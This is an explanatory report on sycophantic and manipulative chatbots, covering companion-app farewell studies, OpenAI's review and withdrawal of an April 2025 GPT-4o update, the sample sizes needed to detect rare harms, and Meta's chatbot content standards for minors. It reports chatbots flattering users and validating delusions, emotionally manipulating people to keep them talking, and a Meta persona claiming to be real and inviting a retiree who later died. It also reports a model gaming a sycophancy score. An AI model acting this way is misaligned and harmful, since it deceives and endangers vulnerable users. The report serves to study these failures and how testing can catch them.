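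Agreement can also stop people from learning. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers, which was that they were even. Of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the share among those who got their examples from an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot tended to supply examples that fitted what the person already believed, as much as a chatbot explicitly instructed to confirm people's guesses did.

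### When engagement isn't approval

People sometimes stay in conversations they aren't enjoying. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had an OpenAI model play the user, chat briefly and then say it was leaving, 200 times on each of six apps. Five apps gave emotionally manipulative replies, in 37.4% of cases on average. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, gave none. The test can't show whether staff designed these replies or the models learned them in training.

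To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies, chosen at random.

| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Average messages the user then sent | Average seconds the user then stayed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A polite goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
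| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| A complaint that it never got an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| A plea that it exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |

In a study by De Freitas and colleagues, every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the polite one did. Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra activity, and enjoyment explained none of it. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three quarters of them the user repeated that they wanted to leave. A measure that counts messages would treat each of these repeated statements as engagement.

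In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would abandon the app. A one-week A/B test would record the extra messages but could miss most of the cancellations. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might detect annoyance better than a measure of continued use, since an annoyed user can keep typing and still press thumbs-down.

### Heavy use and the OpenAI–MIT studies

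The experiments above mostly compare one kind of chatbot with another. In their studies, OpenAI and MIT also looked at how much people used the chatbots.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of users and an automated search of more than 3 million conversations for emotional content. Of the 4,076 survey responses, 1,743 came from "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on at least one day. The rest came from a random sample of people who used that mode. Most conversations were neutral or practical, and a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though most did not. Only people who responded to a pop-up took the survey, so the sample may not represent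 users in general.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the month-long trial. The team asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It randomly assigned them to nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) with a choice of topic (personal, impersonal or free). But it did not assign the amount of use. People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and individual averages ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28.

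The people who talked to ChatGPT longest ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than others who had started at a similar level. This comparison rules out the possibility that heavy users were simply lonelier to begin with, but not the effect of events during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more.

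At equal amounts of use, people with a voice chatbot were slightly less lonely than those with text, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and slightly less dependent, so the summary that voice "didn't make a difference" is too simple. These advantages faded with heavier use. People with the expressive voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those with text. Comparing people at equal amounts of use therefore undoes some of the random assignment, because someone who talks for six minutes by text may differ from someone who does so by voice. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the slight fall in loneliness across all the groups came from ChatGPT or from the time of year.

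A company could get better evidence by asking a random half of its heaviest users to talk to the model less, then comparing the two halves some weeks later. Even if many ignored the request, any difference between the halves would be due to the request, not to who chose to talk more.

Together, the randomised experiments give good evidence that people like agreement and that it can make them more self-righteous in a quarrel. They give some evidence that it slightly reduces their satisfaction with other people. The experiments were too small to establish whether a sycophantic chatbot causes psychosis or suicide, so those claims still depend largely on individual cases.

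### How large a test must be to catch rare harm

OpenAI put the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07%. A company can use that figure to work out how large an A/B test must be to detect a version that raises the risk by a fifth. With 50,000 people on each version, it should expect 35 users with such signs on the old version and 42 on the riskier new one.

Even if the two versions were equally safe, the second group would have at least seven more cases than the first in roughly one test in five. With groups of this size, the usual statistical test would detect the increase only about 12% of the time.

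To detect it 80% of the time, the company needs more people in each group, according to a standard formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests in which there is no real difference, and 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. The two risks, p₁ and p₂, are 0.0007 and 0.00084. The square brackets contain the variation due to chance, and the bottom of the fraction is the square of the difference between the two risks. The answer is about 616,000 people in each group, with roughly 431 cases in the first group and 517 in the second. For a harm ten times rarer, each group would need about 6 million people.

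By the same formula, a test needs only about 38,000 people in each group to detect a rise from 41% to 42% in the share of users who return the next day. The test of 50,000 would probably detect that increase but miss the crises. Even if both groups had exactly 35 cases, the data would be consistent with anything from a 37% fall in risk to a 60% rise. Executives who saw a slide reporting a significant gain in retention and "no significant change" in harm might still take this as evidence that the new version was safe.

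A company as large as OpenAI has enough users for the bigger test. Two groups of 616,000 would be about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in 2025. A start-up with a million users could not run a large enough A/B test.

### Better ways to look for it

A *targeted evaluation* presents the model with a dangerous situation directly, so the company doesn't have to wait for a real user to be in danger. Testers might write messages from someone who believes that his neighbours are sending him coded signals, and count how often the model encourages this belief. If the old version does so in 10% of conversations and the new one in 12%, an increase of a fifth, about 3,800 conversations with each version are enough to detect the difference. The test harms no users and can run before release.

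Testing covers only situations that somebody thought of. Williams and colleagues trained models that became manipulative but often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training improved the scores in some cases but left the harmful behaviour in place. A good score can also be meaningless. In one run in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, a model learned to give the same answer whatever the user said. Its sycophancy score improved by 0.24 because it never changed its answer to please the user, but its accuracy fell by 0.25.

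Many tests also consist of a single question and answer, but some failures appear only after hours of talk. In a *simulated long conversation*, another model plays a user over dozens or hundreds of messages. Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford lab that tested GPT-5, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the model gave excellent advice suited to particular conditions but could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. Simulated conversations could help with this fault. Their value depends on how realistic the simulated user is, and Williams and colleagues had to replace one that wasn't realistic enough. A simulated user also can't lose sleep or a job, so the test can show what a chatbot would say to someone in a crisis but not whether it would cause one.

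A *guardrail metric* is a measure that must not get worse in an A/B test, whatever happens to engagement. Its advantage is that it uses real people, but it needs the large groups calculated above, and measurement errors make them larger still. If software finds every user in crisis but also wrongly flags one healthy user in a thousand, the false alarms add so much noise that each group must grow from 616,000 to about 1.4 million.

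Instead of tracking crises, a company can track a more common sign that may precede them. OpenAI found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of users, and detecting a 20% relative increase in that rate would take about 290,000 people per group. But attachment and crises may not rise together, so a version could pass a test for one and fail a test for the other. Whichever measure it uses, the company should require evidence that any increase in harm is below a set limit, rather than release a version whenever the test finds no significant difference. A test with too few people would then delay a launch instead of allowing it.

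A *slow roll-out* releases the new version to a growing share of users, with a pause at each stage to check for problems. It can provide the sample size that a small A/B test lacks, provided the company keeps a comparable group on the old version. It also limits the damage. With 616,000 people on the riskier version, there would be about 86 extra crises, instead of the 112,000 from a full release. Those 86 crises are still a reason to do the evaluations and simulations first. Each stage also has to last long enough for the harm to develop, because a delusion that takes a month of daily conversation to form won't show up in a week.

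## How a launch review works and how it failed for GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well in the company's safety evaluations and won its A/B test. It reached every ChatGPT user within two days, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. On 2 May, OpenAI published an account of how it had reviewed the update and why the review had missed the problem. The account is unusually detailed for a company describing a release decision, so outsiders can tell which parts of the review could stop a release and which only informed the decision.

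### What could stop a release

By then, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year. For each update, engineers separately tested many small changes to the training, then combined them in one model and put that model through the review.

| Stage | What OpenAI checked | Could it stop a release in April 2025? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | No, they informed the decision |
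| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model seemed to experienced designers who talked to it at length | No, they informed the decision |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether a malicious user could get dangerous help, but also answers about suicide and health | Yes, though tests for false statements and deception mainly tracked progress |
| Frontier risk tests, for the most advanced models | Whether the model could help cause severe harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon | Yes |
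| Red teaming, for the most advanced models and risky new products | Whether testers inside and outside the company could make the model misbehave | The findings carried weight in the final decision |
| Small A/B test | Users' ratings, preferences and patterns of use | No, it informed the decision |

The tests that could stop a release mostly covered harm from users with bad intentions. Sycophancy harms people who intend nothing bad, and a flattering answer may not break any safety rule. Sycophancy did violate OpenAI's Model Spec, the published document that sets out how its models should behave, but the review had no test for it. The company had research projects on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but it had not made any of that work part of the release process. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) adds that ten days before the update, OpenAI dropped mass manipulation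 from its framework for assessing risks before release.

### The version called HH

OpenAI's leaders already had reason to look for problems. In March, Altman and others received a burst of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to a few colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this alerted the company to the new behaviour.

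Turley was meanwhile overseeing the April update. Users in the A/B test preferred a candidate that staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it did too much to keep conversations going and gave too much praise.

OpenAI released it anyway, starting on Thursday 24 April and finishing on Friday. The company expected the change to be subtle, but users complained at once. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. Georgetown Law records a more worrying exchange, in which a user claimed they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking so clearly.

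By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began replacing the model, which took about a day. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published what he said were the old and new instructions. The old ones told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new ones told it to be direct and avoid flattery.

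OpenAI went back to GG, the version from late March, because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. But GG was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". For the second time in a week, the company put measured gains ahead of a problem it had no test for, and this time it knew about the problem. It adjusted GG's system prompt, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with GPT-5, acknowledges that a new system prompt changes a model's answers less than further training does. GPT-4o remained the default until August.

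### Two accounts of the warning

OpenAI and its staff agree about most of these events but not about how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. By its account, some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

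Both accounts could be true. The team may have discussed sycophancy in its channel and then written "tone" in its formal feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also don't date the channel, though they mention it before they describe the decision. The difference affects what the decision-makers knew. If OpenAI's account is complete, they overrode a vague discomfort. If the experts had already identified a fault that the Model Spec prohibits, then either the decision-makers heard the diagnosis and accepted the risk, or the diagnosis became vaguer before it reached them. The messages in the channel would probably settle the question.

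The decision-makers knew that some testers were unhappy, since OpenAI describes weighing the testers' doubts against the good results. OpenAI doesn't identify who made the decision. In July 2025, Georgetown Law's open questions still included who had authorised the release and what score an update needed for approval.

### Why the objection lost

The Model Behavior team couldn't quantify its objection, the A/B test had shown a measured gain, and no rule required OpenAI to give the objection any weight. OpenAI later described the choice as whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". On that view, the testers had to prove that HH was bad, but the company had no test they could have used to do so.

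The A/B result was also poor evidence against the expert testers' warning. People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic version would probably win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one update in five is badly sycophantic, and that the testers object to 80% of the bad updates and 20% of the others. An objection then raises the chance that an update is bad from 20% to 50%. Suppose also that 90% of bad updates win their A/B tests, compared with 60% of the others. If the objection and the win are otherwise unrelated, the win raises that chance further, to 60%. On these assumptions, the win made the warning more credible, but OpenAI treated it as a reason to set the warning aside.

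The objection was also more credible because it came from Model Behavior. That team had spent years making ChatGPT less cautious and robotic and more like a warm companion, so it was unlikely to object to warmth without good reason.

A company could hold a release until someone had tested for the specific fault a tester suspected. Giving every tester a veto would be a mistake, because testers are sometimes wrong and the company could end up releasing very little. If GG flattered users excessively in 10% of test conversations and HH in 20%, a test of about 200 conversations with each version would detect the difference four times out of five. Another model could have graded them in an afternoon. Public sets of sycophancy tests already existed, as Georgetown Law points out, although a test of whether a model agrees with false statements might not have caught gushing praise for a cereal café.

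### How much harm came from the update

HH was the default for only about four days, so it can't explain much of the harm that people have linked to ChatGPT. Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before HH was released. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 crises that occurred during conversations with ChatGPT, but they don't link them to particular versions. Journalists hear about only some cases, so the true number is probably higher, but some of the people involved might have had a crisis without ChatGPT.

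OpenAI's estimates for psychosis or mania and for emotional attachment come from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The paper also estimates that 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million out of 800 million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. The three groups overlap. The estimates cover users who are in distress or attached to the chatbot, whatever the cause. For comparison, Platformer cites figures from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American charity, showing that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year and that 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024.

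The estimates also come from a period after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, so they don't directly measure HH or GG. OpenAI warns that its software can't find enough of the real cases without some false alarms, and that small changes in method can alter the results considerably.

Even with perfect records, it would be hard to isolate the effect of HH. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the later rate applied to them, some 350,000 would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania that week whichever version they were using, and a few thousand extra cases would be hard to notice. The A/B test offers a cleaner comparison because it assigned HH at random. If OpenAI kept those conversations, it could search them for signs of distress, but the test was small and would probably reveal only a large effect.

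### The week of testing in May 2024

The Raine family's lawsuit concerns an earlier decision, the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. The allegation that OpenAI rushed its testing began with a Washington Post investigation in July 2024. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry through a new set of tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and the testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees.

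OpenAI's spokesperson Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future. A member of the team that ran the tests, speaking anonymously, said that a week had been enough, though the timing was "squeezed". He had agreed with company leaders in April that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. His team had also rehearsed the tests for weeks and had human evaluators ready in several cities. These preparations make the process sound less careless than the party does. The advisers who reviewed the results also had limited time, though even the critics had expected the model to pass.

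The family's *First Amended Complaint* makes the more serious allegations that Altman moved the launch forward to 13 May to beat a Google event by one day, that OpenAI compressed months of planned testing into a week, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming. The Post's report supports the one-week testing period and the complaints from employees, but it doesn't mention months of planned tests or Altman overruling anyone. A newer lawsuit, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), repeats both allegations, but this isn't independent evidence for them.

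The tests in the Post's report were for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Three more months of those tests might have revealed nothing about how GPT-4o would respond to a suicidal teenager. The rushed week is therefore evidence about how OpenAI balanced launch dates against safety work in general, but only weak evidence that it neglected mental health.

The complaint's other argument about testing is more relevant to Adam's death. The plaintiffs infer from the *GPT-5 System Card* that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o mostly with single questions. On those tests, GPT-4o got a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI later tested it in multi-turn conversations, the score fell to 73.5%. Anyone can check the scores, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of longer conversations, because OpenAI deliberately filled the newer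 test with difficult cases, which must account for some of the fall. Still, OpenAI plainly took too much reassurance from the perfect score on the old test.

OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025, denying that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company argued that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. The claim about testing may be accurate without refuting the family's main point, because a test can cover every kind of question about suicide and still miss a fault that appears only after hundreds of messages. The test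 records would show how long the test conversations were.

### What became of the promised reforms

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so based on expert judgement or rough measurements, even when the A/B results looked good. It had no such rule in April. OpenAI also promised tests for sycophancy, fuller notes on each update's known limitations and, in some cases, an early trial with volunteers.

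OpenAI introduced the sycophancy test with GPT-5 in August 2025. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. The *GPT-5 System Card* doesn't give a score that would have stopped the release.

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. This is a sensible way to reduce flattery, but it makes the score a less reliable check, because a model may learn to avoid only the flattery that the grader detects. Adler had warned Goldman in the spring that training might teach a model not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". The lower rate among real users is somewhat reassuring, unless the same kind of grader measured it.

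In October OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for every new model. It also reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared the update with GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesirable answers in this category. But across the clinical reviews, clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which makes it hard to set a precise pass mark.

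OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.1, came in November, a few weeks after the Code Orange message about competition. The company described its main chat model as more conversational. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that this model did slightly worse than the October version on the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance. In the A/B test, its answers seemed slightly better on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, but OpenAI had little statistical confidence in either result. The company released the model, said it was investigating, and promised improvements. The addendum contains no sycophancy score.

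This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. GPT-5.1 did better on these tests than the GPT-5 of August, and a new model is usually worse at something. But a blocking criterion needs a limit, and OpenAI didn't publish one, so outsiders can't tell whether a model passed or failed and got an exception. They also can't tell whether the tests have stopped other versions, because unreleased versions don't get system cards.

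The tests have continued to improve. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored higher on tests covering self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health. By April 2026, OpenAI was testing models in long conversations with simulated users who respond to what the model says. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the company checks every answer in these conversations, while its standard tests check only the last one. This addresses the weakness described in the Raine complaint.

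The same card shows why a pass mark would help. On a separate set of difficult self-harm prompts, GPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers 95.9% of the time, down from 98.7% for GPT-5.4, so the failure rate roughly tripled. OpenAI judged the two models on a par overall and said most of the declines across its categories were not statistically significant. It didn't give the number of test conversations, so readers can't tell whether the test was large enough to detect a real decline.

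Some later safeguards seem to have barely reduced OpenAI's popularity. In May 2026 the company described a system that carries notes about serious risks from one conversation to the next. It found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes. A product team has little reason to resist a change like that. The decision is harder when a safer model is less popular, as GPT-5 was with some users.

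OpenAI has shown that it will hold back a model over other dangers. In August 2026 it delayed GPT-6 Astra because it feared that hackers could use the model to outmatch human defenders (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and says that the model responds more safely than its predecessor in high-risk situations and applies limits for under-18s more consistently. A model that helps hackers could do enormous damage quickly, so it may deserve a stricter rule than one that makes users slightly more dependent. But the risk of cyberattacks could already stop a release in April 2025, before OpenAI promised to give behaviour the same status.

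## How Meta wrote its chatbot rules and decided on teenage access

Meta's written rules allowed its chatbots to talk romantically with children, and several departments had approved those rules. By contrast, OpenAI missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o because its launch review did not include a test for it.

### From a judgement to an instruction

A content standard is a document that tells staff and contractors which outputs to accept when they train and test a model. It typically has a rule for each kind of content, such as violence or medical advice, with examples of acceptable and unacceptable outputs. A large company needs something like this because the people who rate its chatbot's answers would otherwise disagree about what is harmful.

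A policy writer might spend a week deciding whether a chatbot may explain how to lose ten kilos in a month. She reads about eating disorders, asks a doctor, thinks about the adults who have good reason to diet, and settles on "acceptable with a health warning". A contractor who later rates an answer to the same question spends thirty seconds finding the example in the standard, checking that the answer has a warning and marking it acceptable. The company doesn't want him to think about eating disorders, and may well grade him on how often he agrees with the standard. If 300 contractors each rate 400 answers a day, they apply the writers' judgements 120,000 times daily.

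The contractors' marks then shape the model, either as a reward signal or as a filter on the training data. Testers use the same standard to count violations, so a mistake in the standard is much harder to find than a mistake by a contractor. A colleague can catch a contractor's mistake by checking the answer against the standard. But if the standard permits a kind of answer it should prohibit, contractors accept it, training allows it, and testers record a violation rate of zero for it, however often the model gives it.

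A standard also sets only a minimum. Meta's included a note that it didn't necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers. But Meta was training its AI characters to increase engagement, as Nie and colleagues described, and filtering the data for safety. If the filter followed the same standard, training would favour whichever acceptable answers kept people talking. Flirting could then become common even if nobody at Meta thought it was ideal.

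### What the standards allowed

In August 2025 Reuters revealed the contents of Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carries the Reuters report. The document ran to more than 200 pages and covered the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved the standards. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine.

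Under the standards, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". It could also praise a child's attractiveness, but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. One example the standards deemed acceptable involved an eight-year-old. Senator Markey, who wrote to Meta that September, found it inexplicable that the standards had ever included such a passage. He also noted that Meta supposedly bars children from its platforms.

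Other rules made fine distinctions between similar cases. For the request "kids fighting", a chatbot could produce an image of a boy punching a girl, but not a realistic image of one small girl impaling another. It could not give definitive medical, legal or financial advice in phrases like "I recommend". It could write a false story about a living member of the British royal family having a sexually transmitted infection, provided it added that the story was untrue. The rules prohibited hate speech but allowed a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

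Many of these rules are easy to apply. A contractor can check in seconds whether an answer contains a disclaimer or the words "I recommend", but can't tell whether readers will believe the story about the royal or pass it on without the disclaimer. Contractors could agree almost perfectly on how to apply such rules and still let through a good deal of harm.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the examples involving children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them, and Stone said the company should never have allowed such conversations. He acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. The company had not revised the other passages that Reuters raised, and it declined to share the new version of the rules.

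"Erroneous" could mean that a writer made a mistake and the approvers missed it. The limit at age 13 makes this less likely, because someone evidently considered what a chatbot could say to a child and decided where to set the limit. The word could also mean that the standards contradicted a stricter policy kept elsewhere. Stone said that Meta's policies prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors. That may be true, but a contractor with a general policy in one document and a worked example in another will probably follow the example.

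Deleting a passage also doesn't change a model that Meta has already trained. The company has to find and correct the old ratings that relied on the passage, retrain the model or add a filter, and test the result. Even a strict rule doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will follow it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with users of all ages, in more graphic terms than even the standards allowed. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* describes court testimony by Damon McCoy, a professor at the university, that chatbots broke Meta's content policies up to 67% of the time in the company's own tests. Meta says it never released the product it was testing.

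Even so, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, considers documents like this some of the best available evidence of how a chatbot is likely to behave, and wishes companies were more open about them. OpenAI publishes its equivalent, the Model Spec. Publishing the rules can also help people who want forbidden content, because they can study the limits. But Meta removed the passages about children within weeks of a journalist's questions, which suggests that nobody there was prepared to defend them in public.

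### The chatbot that invited a man to New York

Adults were also at risk under the standards. Reuters reported in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) that Meta's guidelines also let chatbots claim to be real people. Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired man from New Jersey with cognitive impairments, had been messaging a Meta persona called "Big sis Billie" on Facebook Messenger. According to The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm*, the conversation seemed romantic, and the chatbot insisted it was real and repeatedly invited him to visit.

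The chatbot gave him a made-up address in New York City and a door code. His family begged him to stay at home, but he set out late at night to meet it. IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?* reports that he fell in a car park near a railway station at Rutgers University, injured his head and neck, and died in hospital three days later. His daughter Julie told Reuters that she could understand a chatbot trying to get a user's attention, perhaps to sell something, but that "for a bot to say 'Come visit me' is insane". Meta declined to comment on the circumstances of his death.

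A chatbot that flirts with enough people, tells them it is a real woman and gives them an address will probably lead someone to go there. A reviewer who considered these behaviours separately might have accepted all of them, because Meta was building companions for romantic conversation, fictional characters often claim to be real, and an invented address is harmless in a story. Together, the behaviours were dangerous, particularly for a man who could not reliably tell that the character was fictional.

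A rule that a chatbot must never claim to be human would have been simple to write and fairly simple to test. Testers could ask each persona whether it was real, in many different ways and after long conversations. They would need to ask many times, because a persona that passed 100 times in a row could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 passes without a failure.

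### Who decided about companions and minors

The standards don't explain why Meta let teenagers use romantic chatbots. Some of the answer is in emails and messages that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained for a child-safety lawsuit against the company. They became public on 26 January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved minors' access to companions after safety staff warned that the chatbots were capable of sexual interactions.

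Meta released the companions in early 2024. That January, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults have romantic companions with under-18 personas. He wrote that he didn't believe creating and marketing such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block it, because "it sexualizes minors". Other employees wanted parents to be able to turn the chatbots off. Nick Clegg, the head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that, and predicted an "inevitable societal backlash".

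The documents cover four separate decisions, and the evidence about Zuckerberg differs for each.

| Decision | What the documents attribute to Zuckerberg | Where the attribution comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Romantic chats between adults and under-18 personas | Block them | An unnamed employee's message, February 2024 |
| Sexually explicit chats with minors | Block them for at least younger teenagers | The same message |
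| Romantic chats with minors that aren't explicit | No specific decision, though staff were building romance chatbots open to under-18s | Messages between two employees, March 2024 |
| Parental controls | Reject them | The same exchange |

According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, Zuckerberg wanted the company to be "less restrictive than proposed", to present its approach in terms of choice and "non-censorship", and to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex.

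Torrez alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Stone replied that the state had cherry-picked the documents, and that even these showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create under-18 personas for romance. Stone is right about what the documents show on under-18 personas, since the position attributed to Zuckerberg was the one that Sinha and Davis wanted.

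His reply doesn't settle the other two decisions. A ban on explicit conversation doesn't rule out romantic conversation, and the passages that Reuters had found in the Content Risk Standards allowed a chatbot to be romantic with a child. They barred it from describing the child as desirable, at least if the child was under 13. This doesn't prove who wrote the passages, but a writer could have followed the reported instruction about explicit chats and still produced them.

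The evidence that Zuckerberg decided against parental controls is clear but indirect. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the chatbots off, but that leaders of the generative AI group had "pushed back stating Mark decision". Those leaders may have reported him accurately, or exaggerated a casual remark to end an argument. The documents that Reuters describes include nothing Zuckerberg wrote himself. Still, staff seem to have believed that he had decided, and few employees keep arguing once they believe that.

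Some documents may also be missing. Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit* says New Mexico accused Meta of refusing to produce all its internal records about the chatbots, while Meta argued that the records were irrelevant and outside an earlier court order. If the state chose the worst messages from an incomplete set, the full record could make Meta look better or worse. Zuckerberg's own messages and the stricter proposal discussed on 20 February would be the most useful additions.

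Whatever those records contain, Meta had considered this harm. Clegg, one of its most senior executives, anticipated both the use and the backlash. The evidence on parental controls suggests that someone with authority knew about the risk and accepted it. It isn't clear, however, that anyone with the authority to reject the standards' passages about children ever read them.

### What Meta has changed for teenagers

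In October 2025, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' one-to-one chats with AI characters. Employees had reportedly sought something similar about nineteen months earlier, though the new control would leave the Meta AI assistant on. Meta already limited teenagers to a select group of characters, on subjects such as sport, hobbies and education.

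On 23 January 2026, before the controls for characters had arrived, Meta said it would go further and pause teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide. The pause would cover anyone who had given a teenager's birthday and anyone Meta's software identified as a likely teenager. Oreskovic (2026) points out in *Meta halts teen access to AI characters* that Meta disclosed this quietly in an update to the October post, days before the New Mexico trial. The update also came three days before the internal messages became public. Meta said it was building a new version of the characters. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why only teenagers had to stop using the old one.

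The pause protects far more teenagers than an optional control could. If one parent in ten turned on supervision and half of those parents switched the characters off, an optional control would protect one teenager in twenty. Meta says the number of American teenagers under supervision more than doubled in a year, but it didn't give the number in that announcement.

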